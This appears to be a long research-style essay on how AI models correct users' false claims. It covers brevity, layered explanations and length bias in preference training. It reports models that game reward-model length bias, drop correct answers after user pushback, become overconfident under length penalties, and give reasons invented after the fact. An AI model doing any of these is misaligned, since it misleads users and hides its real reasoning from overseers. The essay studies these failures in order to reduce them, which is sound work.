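Hidden reasoning helps less when the hard part is challenging the user. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) built questions and requests around roughly 13,000 claims, with wording from neutral to a demand for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning turned on or increased, six models challenged 1.6 to 13 percentage points more of the false claims, but still let 26–42% pass. In a sample of 240 failures from two of the models, the reasoning often included support for the user's claim and left out evidence against it.

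Reasoning can even introduce errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which a model answers correctly without thinking but gives a false answer when it thinks first.

Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports that reasoning models are better at rejecting false claims that a user states outright, but no better at resisting false premises hidden in a question. That is encouraging for the ibuprofen user, whose claim is explicit. But the announcement gives no results for instructions to be brief, so the finding about 11 of 17 models still applies only to older models that did not reason before answering.

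None of these experiments combined hidden reasoning, a brevity instruction and a false claim. Hidden reasoning probably removes the loss when the model has to work something out, as with the investor's percentages, but we don't know whether it also stops brevity from suppressing corrections.

It is safest to let the model reason before it answers, and to apply the length limit only to the visible answer. If a model has no hidden reasoning, the product can have it draft the full case where the user won't see it, then write the short version from that draft. The user waits longer but has no more to read, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a few seconds' wait need not make an answer seem worse.

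A team should also check whether its brevity instruction suppresses corrections. It can collect false claims like those its users make, run them with and without the instruction, and count how often the model disagrees. It needs about 290 claims under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the disagreement rate from 80% to 70%. It should count responses that give a wrong fact as the correction separately from responses that never say the claim is false, since more reasoning is more likely to fix the first problem than the second.

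### Planning a short answer instead of cutting off a long one

Developers can also shorten answers by stopping the model once it reaches a limit. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking for a short answer from the start, using 330 questions and three small open models. In their method, the researchers instruct the model to give a complete answer in about 200 words. If the answer runs long, software pushes the model to stop, but only at a natural break such as the end of a sentence. Unlike a length penalty in training, this method requires no retraining.

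The method made answers 47.6% shorter, and an AI judge gave them an average of 8.04 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for the models' usual answers. The usual answers scored 6.46 when the researchers cut them off at the same length, and only 6.82 when they also removed the unfinished sentence at the end.

Most of the benefit came from the instruction, which by itself shortened answers by 45.3% and scored 8.07. A model that is told its limit can choose what to include, while a cut removes whatever comes last. In one case, a user asked for five examples. When the model was cut off without regard to sentence endings, it stopped partway through the third example, after 390 tokens. With the full method, it gave all five in 421 tokens.

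The padded ibuprofen reply shows how badly a reply can turn out when it is shortened by cutting off the end. Its first 42 words stop mid-sentence at "You mentioned that you think it's fine". Removing that unfinished sentence leaves a reply that ends by telling him that many people take ibuprofen without any problems. The planned answer, also 42 words long, contains the verdict, the alternative, the reason and the warning.

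The judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of the planned answers, compared with 12.6% of the usual answers, although a check by hand suggested that it reported too many gaps overall. A fixed length target can also make a short answer longer. One model's mathematics answers grew from 183 tokens to 260 because the instruction asked for about 200 words.

That target would be useless for corrections, since even the full case on ibuprofen is only 190 words long. It is better to tell the model which parts to include than how many words to write. The instruction "Say whether the claim is wrong, what is right instead, and the one reason that decides it" would produce about 20 words for the investor and a few more for a harder case.

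### How many reasons to give

One decisive reason won't convince everybody, so a designer may want the assistant to give more. In three experiments reported in *Refutations of Equivocal Claims*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) found that four to six counterarguments reduced belief in a claim at least as much as two did, provided that they were relevant. They did not find that the additional counterarguments made people defensive and strengthened the mistaken belief, as some researchers had worried.

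Extra reasons are therefore unlikely to backfire, but they may still not be worth the user's time. These experiments also used claims that people could reasonably argue either way, so a larger drop in belief did not always bring participants closer to the truth.

Better evidence supports giving one reason instead of none. In *The Effectiveness of Short-Format Refutational Fact-Checks* (2020), Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues compared a plain "false" label with a refutation of at most 140 characters. Both reduced belief in false claims. The refutation worked no better than the label after a day, but better after a week. The investor's 20-word answer has 85 characters, well under that limit. A team that measures users' beliefs only straight after a correction may underestimate what the reason adds, so it should ask some users again a week later.

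American credit law provides a rough upper limit on how many reasons to give. A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant its main reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires no particular number, but its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. That figure is the regulators' judgment, not an experimental result. Rejected applicants also have more use for several reasons than the investor does, because each one may be something they can fix before applying again.

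A correction should usually give one reason. A second is worth adding if it could still convince someone who doubted the first. Telling the investor that she needs a 25% rise to recover wouldn't do that, because it depends on the same arithmetic. More detail about blood flow in the kidney wouldn't do it for the ibuprofen user either, but a link to Healthify's warning could, since he can read it without relying on what the assistant told him.

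## Offering the full reasons on request

One reason is enough for most corrections, but some users will want the rest. A layered answer can provide them without making everyone else read them, as long as the first layer includes everything users need.

### Explanations on request since MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It drew its conclusions from if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. When MYCIN asked for information about a patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was working on, which showed why it needed the information. Typing WHY again brought up the larger question behind the rule. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had led to a conclusion. A chatbot user who types "why?" after a correction usually wants the kind of answer HOW gave.

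Later systems offered explanations too, but researchers knew little about who would use them. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed that people took explanations for granted without any theory of why users would want them. They suggested that users' interest in an explanation might depend on their expertise, the type of explanation and whether they agreed with the system.

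In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people consult explanations when the advice surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to continue. They also concluded that people won't use an explanation that takes too much effort to reach. A correction is likely to surprise the user, and people look longer at an AI's output when it contradicts them. The designer determines how much effort it takes to reach the reasons.

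### Adding detail one press at a time

Progressive disclosure means showing a simple version first and more detail only when the user asks. The method goes back to the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, and originally hid advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed it for explanations after finding that users liked detail less than they had expected to.

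In one study, a program rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall rating, and another also colored each word by its effect on that rating. Before trying them, 74 people expected the colored version to be slightly more accurate. After using both, they split 37 to 37 over which one they would choose again.

Thirteen people called the coloring distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. About a quarter of those who chose the plain version did so because they thought it considered the text as a whole, but both versions only added up the effects of single words. One person rejected the coloring because it marked "isolated", a word from the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant. The plain version used the same model, so it made the same mistake without showing it. A short first answer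 can likewise hide errors that would have made the user doubt the verdict.

In a follow-up with 12 students, some could see the word colors only by pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One of them wanted to press it again for bullet points on why the program worked as it did. This gave Springer and Whittaker the idea for a design in which the first press would bring up one sentence of explanation, the next would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would reveal the remaining words and the data behind the model. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test the whole sequence.

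The first press could show the ibuprofen user how the drugs affect the kidney, and the next could show the studies. Some readers will stop before each extra press, though.

### How many people open the reasons

Two studies at the University of British Columbia examined explanations on request in a tutoring program. The program taught students an algorithm for puzzles in which every choice must satisfy several constraints, as in a timetable. When the program classified a student as using its tools badly, it showed a hint with a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" The button led to as many as six pages of explanation.

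In the earlier study, *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021), 24 of 30 students opened the explanations at least once. Those 24 opened them for about three quarters of their hints and looked at the pages for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint. Deeper pages got fewer visits, and nobody opened the deepest one, which explained how the program ranked its hints. The six students who never pressed the button said that the hint was clear enough or that they hadn't wanted one. These figures may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers had shown the students how to open the explanations.

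In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and enjoyment of effortful thinking. The earlier study had suggested that such students would benefit from explanations but tend to neglect them. Only 7 of 16 pressed the button for an explanation, and only 3 went beyond the first page. Of the nine who didn't press it, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button and two wanted to concentrate on the problem.

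For another 20 students, the first page opened automatically beside the hint, and a message asked anyone who closed the explanation within 27 seconds to reconsider. Fourteen of them went on to further pages. On average, they gained 70% of the marks still available to them on a test, compared with 20% in the group that had to press the button. The groups were small, so a gap this large needs to be confirmed by another study. Reading more did not always lead to more learning, since the two students in the button group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

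Opening the page automatically probably had more effect than the message, since 7 of the 10 students who saw the message dismissed it. Students looked at the page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds on each of the first three occasions, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth. In an early trial, the explanation was so prominent that students read it before the hint and became confused, so the researchers made the hint larger.

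Bahel and colleagues suggest going back to showing explanations at the press of a button when a student's attention declines. A chatbot could similarly show its reasons for the first few corrections, then put later ones behind a button. This makes most sense when the user can check the reasons or wants to learn.

### What can't wait for a click

A warning that users must see can't be shown only on request. If the ibuprofen warning were behind a button and users opened it as often as people did in the two tutoring studies, between 20% and 56% of users would never see it. A clear label would help only those who notice the button.

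To sort the full case into layers, a designer can ask of each sentence what would happen to a user who never saw it:

| Part of the ibuprofen answer | Where it belongs | If he never sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about acetaminophen | First layer | He keeps his mistaken belief |
| The three drugs together can injure the kidneys | First layer | He doesn't know what he is risking |
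| Symptoms that call for a doctor today | First layer, unless he has said he hasn't taken any | He may ignore a kidney injury |
| Naproxen and diclofenac are no safer | Second layer, if the first sends him to a pharmacist | He may switch to one of them, though the pharmacist would probably stop him |
| The risk is higher for people over 65 or with kidney disease | Second layer, unless the assistant knows that this applies to him | The advice is the same, but he may take it less seriously |
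| How the drugs affect the kidney, and what the studies found | Second layer | The advice is the same |

The 22-word answer with a button is therefore enough only if the user has said he hasn't taken any ibuprofen yet. Otherwise, the assistant should show the 42-word version.

The first layer can be incomplete as long as it isn't misleading. Conati and colleagues wanted their explanations to be both accurate and complete, but gave up completeness where it would have overwhelmed students. "The three drugs together can injure your kidneys" is acceptably incomplete. "Ibuprofen is dangerous" would be just as short, but it would mislead him about a medicine that many people take safely.

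Even a visible warning may go unread. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about software that helps doctors make decisions. The interviewees wanted a summary first and more detail on demand, but the clinicians expected people to skip or forget disclaimers, and some worried that users would tire of pop-ups. Some of the experts wanted the software to block uses outside its intended purpose, while some clinicians preferred to judge this for themselves. A chatbot can at least make its warnings specific, with "Call a doctor today if your ankles are swelling" instead of "Consult a healthcare professional," so that the user knows what to look for.

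### People want control without an extra step

A button also has a cost for people who do want the reasons. In a study of simulated smartwatches, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, had 44 people watch short videos of everyday activities and imagine that they were the person filming. An assistant then suggested something to do on a digital device, such as opening a running playlist. Each participant tried four versions:

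- no reasons
- a written explanation
- four icons with short labels, giving the assistant's guess at the person's goal, activity, location and the object in use
- the same icons, shown automatically only when the system was unsure and otherwise available through a button

Compared with always showing the icons, showing them selectively made people less satisfied with the suggestions and 5.8 percentage points less likely to accept one. Trust and understanding did not clearly differ. The selective version didn't seem to save time, either. Compared with seeing no reasons, people took 2.7 seconds longer to decide when the icons were selective and 1.9 seconds longer when they were always visible.

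In interviews, 30 of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort the selective version required, yet 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations. They may want to choose just once how much they see, which a saved preference would allow.

The study didn't measure whether people made better decisions. Accepting fewer suggestions could be an improvement if the suggestions were poor. People can also read an icon at a glance, so always showing icons takes much less of their time than always showing 168 words about ibuprofen.

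The experiment is also relevant to designers who want the assistant to show its reasons automatically when it is unsure. In a check of 27 videos, the model's stated confidence had no clear relation to human ratings of whether its suggestion was right (a correlation of 0.17). A score that combined stated confidence with how closely several answers to the same question agreed was more strongly correlated with the ratings (0.56). Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be a poor way to decide when to show its reasons.

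### Hiding the verdict is a different design

Some evidence that seems to favor giving explanations on request comes from a study that also hid the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the on-demand version, people saw neither its suggestion nor its reasons until they pressed a button. Another version made people decide before seeing the suggestion, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. All three were cognitive forcing functions, designs meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

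When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using these three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. People using the forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the reasons immediately and 49% for people with no AI, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people using the forcing designs and people given immediate explanations were almost equally accurate.

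The 48% figure combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so it can't show how well the on-demand button works by itself. It also can't show that hiding only the reasons reduces overreliance, because a layered answer shows the verdict from the start. A correction has to show its verdict immediately, because the ibuprofen user thinks he's right and would have no reason to ask for a hidden one.

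### Making the second layer easy to check

The layout of the reasons affects whether they help a user who opens them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 125 students ten worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Nine of the ten contained an error. One group read ordinary text, and the others used an interactive display with highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram.

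Students reading the ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for interactive highlighted text, 82.5% for interactive code and 85.6% for the interactive diagram. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students using the interactive displays also located the faulty step in 79.3% to 85.2% of cases, compared with 66.1% for plain text, which is a stronger result. They took slightly less time, at 58 to 60 seconds per problem instead of 65, but that difference could be due to chance.

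The reasons in this experiment were interactive but not optional, so it gives no evidence for hiding them. It does suggest that people check reasons better when they can follow one step at a time with the original problem in view. The displays also used matching colors for the same quantity, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test each feature separately, so it isn't clear which one helped. For the investor, a second layer on these lines could be very simple:

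> Start: 100
>
> After a 20% fall: 100 − 20 = 80
>
> After a 20% rise: 80 + 16 = 96

She can find a mistake in these lines faster than in a paragraph. The ibuprofen user couldn't check steps like these, so the full reasons he gets on request should begin with the link to Healthify.

### Wording the offer

Many chatbot answers end with an offer such as "Let me know if you'd like me to explain any of this in more detail." If an assistant has just told an investor, "No, you are still down 4%," the offer takes nearly 4 seconds to read, longer than the correction itself. She learns almost nothing from it, since she can already type "why?" If every answer ends with the same line, she may also miss the one offer that would have been useful.

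An offer is worth making when it leads to something specific that the user might not think to ask for, and it should name that thing. The ibuprofen user can see from "Which other painkillers should I avoid?" that there are others, but not from "Learn more". Four of the nine students who ignored Bahel and colleagues' explanations saw no need for them, and a specific label could help such people notice a need.

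Three of the nine missed the button, so it should always appear directly below the verdict. A button also takes less attention than a sentence because regular users don't have to read it each time. Where there are no buttons, as in a voice assistant, the spoken offer should be rare and short, such as "I can also tell you which other painkillers to avoid."

An assistant that offers to say more must not hold back something important to keep the conversation going. An offer like "There's one danger most people don't know about. Want to hear it?" breaks the rule about warnings, no matter how many people say yes.

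### Reasons that the assistant makes up afterwards

When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN displayed the rules it had used. The tutoring program likewise built its explanations from the scores that had selected the hint. A chatbot asked "why?" writes new text, which may describe what led to its verdict or may be a plausible defense of a verdict it reached some other way. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues note that critics have called models' explanations of their own answers unreliable and unfaithful to the actual reasoning.

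This matters little when the user can check the reason. The investor can confirm that 20% of 80 is 16, regardless of when the assistant worked it out. But the ibuprofen user might take a detailed explanation about the kidney as a sign that the assistant had considered his case carefully, when it may have written the explanation only after he asked. In the mole experiment, GPT-4V likewise wrote its reasons after another system had made the prediction.

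Such reasons are hard to detect by reading them. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues had three people rate the "faithfulness" of the smartwatch's explanation, by which they meant how well each part supported its suggestion. The median ratings were between 5.0 and 6.7 out of 7. But a reason can support a suggestion even if it played no part in producing it.

A team can test this by changing a fact the reason depends on. If the investor's fund rose 25% instead of 20%, the assistant should agree that she is back where she started. If it still says she is down and offers similar arithmetic, the arithmetic did not produce the verdict. One pair proves little, but a few hundred would show how often the verdict depends on the stated reason.

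It also helps if the model writes its reasons first. The product can take the short answer from a hidden draft of the full case and store the rest behind the button. The short answer and the full reasons will then at least be consistent, and the user won't have to wait for the reasons. The draft may still leave out something that influenced the model. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks that the model's reasoning before an answer reflect what really leads to that answer, but asking for this doesn't guarantee it.

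If there is no stored draft, the assistant should work through the question again when the user asks why, instead of simply defending its first answer. If it reaches a different answer, it should open its reply by saying that the first one was wrong.

### Who decides how long the answer is

Users know how much time they have and how much they already understand, so their requests should usually decide how many reasons they get. But they can't ask for a warning they don't know they need. They may also not realize that asking for short answers can make a model less likely to correct them, as happened with 11 of the 17 models in the *Phare* benchmark. Someone who chooses "concise" in a settings menu and forgets could miss corrections for months without noticing. A team that offers such a setting should test whether the model still corrects false claims at every level.

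The company behind a product can also set the answer length for all users, for example with GPT-5's setting for the length of visible answers. This is convenient but crude, because the same setting applies to the answers about the fund and about ibuprofen. The investor loses nothing if her answer shrinks from 115 words to 20, but a shorter ibuprofen answer may leave out the sentence about swollen ankles.

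A product could instead adapt to each user. Conati and colleagues found that less conscientious students tended to learn more when they had explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. Few chatbots could reasonably give users a personality test, but they can record who opens the reasons. They could then show the reasons by default to someone who opens them after nearly every correction, with an easy way to change back.

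AI companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for answers that are thorough but don't waste the user's time with redundant text. Users and businesses building on the model can change this default. OpenAI also asks its models not to change their position just to agree with the user. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, volunteer information the user would want, and avoid needless caveats.

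These rules support a short, clear correction but leave the number of reasons to judgment, so a designer has to add a more precise rule. A workable one is that the user's request or saved setting determines how many reasons appear, and the product's default applies when the user has expressed no preference. Under this rule, the response always includes the verdict, the corrected fact and any warning the user needs.

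## Training a model not to pad its answers

Preference training can make a model less likely to follow a rule about how many reasons to show, because it can teach the model to give longer answers. Even a slight preference for length among raters can be amplified by training.

### How a slight preference for length becomes padding

Most preference training assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that people usually pick the answer with the higher one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the two scores:

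> P(A beats B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Suppose that raters who compare two equally good answers pick the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. To predict that 60%, the reward model has to add 0.4 points for every 100 words:

> score = quality + 0.4 × words ÷ 100

A 42-word reply about ibuprofen replaced the padded 179-word one. If raters uninfluenced by length would choose the short reply 60% of the time, its quality is 0.4 points higher.

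| Reply | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 words | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 179 words | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.32 |

The length bonus outweighs the difference in quality, so the reward model predicts that the padded reply will win 54% of comparisons.

Training then favors the padded reply. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best result the assistant can reach under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model:

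> new probability of an answer is proportional to old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

β is the strength of that penalty. If β is 0.1, the padded reply's lead of about 0.15 points multiplies its odds by 4.4, so an assistant that used to write each version half the time now writes the padded one 81% of the time. If β is 0.05, it writes the padded one 95% of the time.

The bonus applies to every question, whether or not a longer answer would help. Suppose the lengths of the original model's answers to a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s words, and quality doesn't depend on length. The average answer then grows by a simple amount:

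> added words = bonus per word × s² ÷ β

With a bonus of 0.004 per word, a spread of 30 words and β at 0.1, the average answer gains 36 words, or 144 if the spread is 60. Training can only amplify padding that the model already produces some of the time, so using examples to teach it consistently short corrections before preference training should help.

### Length bias in real training runs

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in an early study, *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a small Llama model on three collections of preferences. In the first, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second used upvotes on technical questions, and the third used artificial preferences between dialogue replies. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, respectively, so the data favored length only slightly.

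The reward models strongly tended to give longer answers higher scores. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was between 0.55 and 0.72. After training on WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The reward also rose, but only 2% of the increase came from better scores among answers of similar length. That share was 27% for the dialogue replies and 53% for the technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the maximum length.

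The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers near a target number of tokens. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On the other two collections, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model. The judges may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and the dialogues, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text than the length formula did, and the judges liked it less.

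Reward models have improved since then, but training can still make answers much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then tested it on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests:

| Qwen3-8B | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
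| Standard reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Reinforcement learning with a rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Standard training did improve the answers, but the last row shows that they could improve without doubling in length. Standard training lengthened the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers from 737 tokens to 1,993, and its score on another test, AlpacaEval, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. With the rescaled reward, its answers averaged 859 tokens and scored 44.1.

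The scores from the reward model in these runs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, correlated only weakly with length (0.13) in one comparison by Lamparth and colleagues of 64 answers to the same everyday prompt. A small model wrote those answers, so the correlation may differ for Qwen's. Even with a weak correlation, training could still change answer length.

### Newer reward models can favor short answers

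The bias doesn't always favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they prepared three answers: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

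The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the answers had ordinary lengths. It chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that doing so can overcorrect for length.

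The newer reward models don't prefer short answers on every task. On everyday prompts, Lamparth and colleagues found that three of the four newer models mildly favored longer answers and one mildly favored shorter ones. For ordinary answers to math problems, all four models' scores were almost uncorrelated with length. The length penalty in Fein and colleagues' test may therefore appear mainly when an answer is far longer than usual.

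A bias towards short answers could also make corrections worse. If a user mistakenly thinks three drugs are safe together, "Yes, that's fine" is shorter than any useful correction. A team should test its reward model on pairs of its own corrections, including some where the extra words are padding and some where they contain a necessary warning.

A preference for longer text is not always a mistake, so it is also important to compare reward models' choices with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, including length, jargon and vagueness. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's, which means the reward model tended to choose text with features that people mildly disliked.

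### Penalizing length

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for every word. In the ibuprofen example, a penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words cancels the bonus, and the better reply scores higher again. But a team doesn't know the size of the bonus, which can differ between math problems and everyday questions.

Suppose the team sets the penalty at 2.4 points, which leaves a net penalty of 2 points per 100 words. The 42-word reply is 28 words longer than the 14-word bare verdict, so it loses 0.56 points. Training will keep the warning and the reason only if more than 64% of raters would prefer the longer reply if length didn't influence them. A strong enough penalty would remove both even if nearly all raters wanted them.

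Subtracting a length penalty from the score also lets the model earn points without answering well. If all its attempts at a hard question are equally bad, the shortest one scores highest, and training pushes the model towards saying less. Li and colleagues found that answers quickly got shorter and performance dropped severely at every penalty strength they tried. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the unpenalized model's answers 56% of the time.

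Li and colleagues' alternative is to multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length:

> new reward = reward × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length)

The average is taken over the model's own attempts at the same question, so answers to hard questions can be longer. In the main experiments, α was 0.33, which means an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one half as long keeps 86%. Being brief therefore raises the reward mainly when the answer is already good. Halving the length of an average-length answer gains about 0.10 points if its reward before the length penalty was 0.9, but only 0.01 if it was 0.1.

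This method keeps answers from getting longer during training but doesn't necessarily make them short. Qwen3-8B's answers were 1,171 tokens long before training and 1,178 after, or roughly 900 words, so a model that already pads its corrections may keep padding them. Raising α doesn't solve the problem by itself, because at 1.0 the answers became much shorter but improved little over the original model's. The rescaled reward also still depends on a reward model that can reward the wrong things.

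### Changing the training pairs

A team can also try to stop the reward model from learning the bias. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from the training data until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. On technical questions, answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time.

On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data chose the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. On the dialogue replies, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the data overall doesn't remove length as an easy clue. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most pairs and were confident mainly about those in which the longer answer won. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually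 picked the longer answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs instead of removing them. They rewrote answers to exaggerate a feature such as wordiness, labeled the rewritten version as the worse answer, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. Across all five features, the share of the model's choices that conflicted with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so it still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs.

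If the longer answer loses in every added pair, the reward model may learn that shorter is always better. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two ways of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favored the longer answer. For corrections, a safer set of pairs would also contain short answers that lose because they leave out something the user needs:

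| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What the pair is meant to teach |
|---|---|---|
| The 42-word ibuprofen reply | The 179-word padded reply | Leave out greetings, repetition and empty hedges |
| The 42-word ibuprofen reply | The 22-word reply, when the user may already have taken a tablet | Keep a warning that the user needs |
| "No, you are still down 4%," with the sum | "Yes, you're back where you started" | Correct the user even though agreeing takes fewer words |
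| A short reply that admits a doubt affecting the decision | The same reply without the doubt | Keep useful uncertainty |

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results support only the first kind of pair. The others follow from the risks of overcorrection and would need testing.

### Removing the length signal from a finished reward model

Two other methods leave the training data alone and adjust the reward model afterwards. The first estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it, so an answer gets credit only for scoring higher than others of similar length. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published version of this method on five reward models. When answers to all the everyday prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

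But training compares answers to the same question, and within each question the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the four newer reward models switched from mildly favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. This can happen because some questions call for longer answers than others, so an adjustment that fits all questions on average may be too strong for the answers to any one of them.

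The other method changes the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues separately averaged the activity for padded and for concise correct answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents length. They removed that direction before the reward model calculated its score. On the math problems, this reduced the length bias in the model that favored padding and in the models that penalized it, without lowering their accuracy on concise answers.

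Lamparth and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to everyday prompts. With four of the five reward models, the adjusted version's picks won 51.5–54.4% of comparisons against the unadjusted version's picks, after allowing for length. With the fifth, they won only 46.2%. The two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be useful. Fein and colleagues found that this kind of simple adjustment did not work for sycophancy, so removing the length direction won't make a reward model more likely to reward disagreement.

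### Learning from how people read

Another approach is to judge answers by how users read them. Chang and colleagues used the mouse movements and gaze they had recorded to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that used reading behavior.

The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. When the predictions excluded gaze data and relied mainly on mouse movements, the models' answers became 11% shorter. An AI judge rated these answers 0.35 points higher than before on a ten-point scale, compared with a gain of 0.12 when the predictions came from the text alone. Training directly on people's stated preferences shortened answers by 9% but improved ratings by only 0.11 points. In this small collection, neither stated preferences nor mouse movements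 led the models to write longer answers.

For short corrections, though, the method has three weaknesses. Mouse movements reveal little about how people read a short reply. The predictions also relied partly on reading time, and a system that counts longer reading as approval may give the investor's correction a low score even if she is satisfied after reading it for five seconds. Finally, the reward model needs a recording of someone reading each answer, so every new round of training requires new users who agree to have their behavior tracked.

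### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A remedy that shortens answers can cause other problems, because training may stop exploiting one flaw in the reward model and start exploiting a related one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose the reward model also takes off 0.04 points when an answer admits uncertainty. A 12-word hedge gains about 0.05 points for its length and loses 0.04 for admitting uncertainty, so training slightly favors keeping it. Once the team cancels the length bonus, the same hedge loses 0.04 points overall, and training starts to remove it even where the uncertainty is justified.

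Reward models seem to penalize expressions of uncertainty. In Fein and colleagues' tests, all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". They also chose the correct answer less often when only the correct answer began with this phrase.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. They did four training runs each with no length penalty, a weaker penalty and a stronger one. The table gives the averages for the runs with no penalty and the runs with the stronger one.

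| Measure | No penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers abandoned after the user pushed back | 58% | 60% |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The model did not clearly become more sycophantic, but it had already abandoned 65% of its right answers before training, which left limited room for it to get worse.

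The drop in trivia accuracy is uncertain, since the penalized model's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, and the researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. But the result is worrying for corrections, because a user who reads a short, confident and wrong correction has no hint that it needs checking. Neither the multiple-choice score nor the length of the answers would have revealed the problem.

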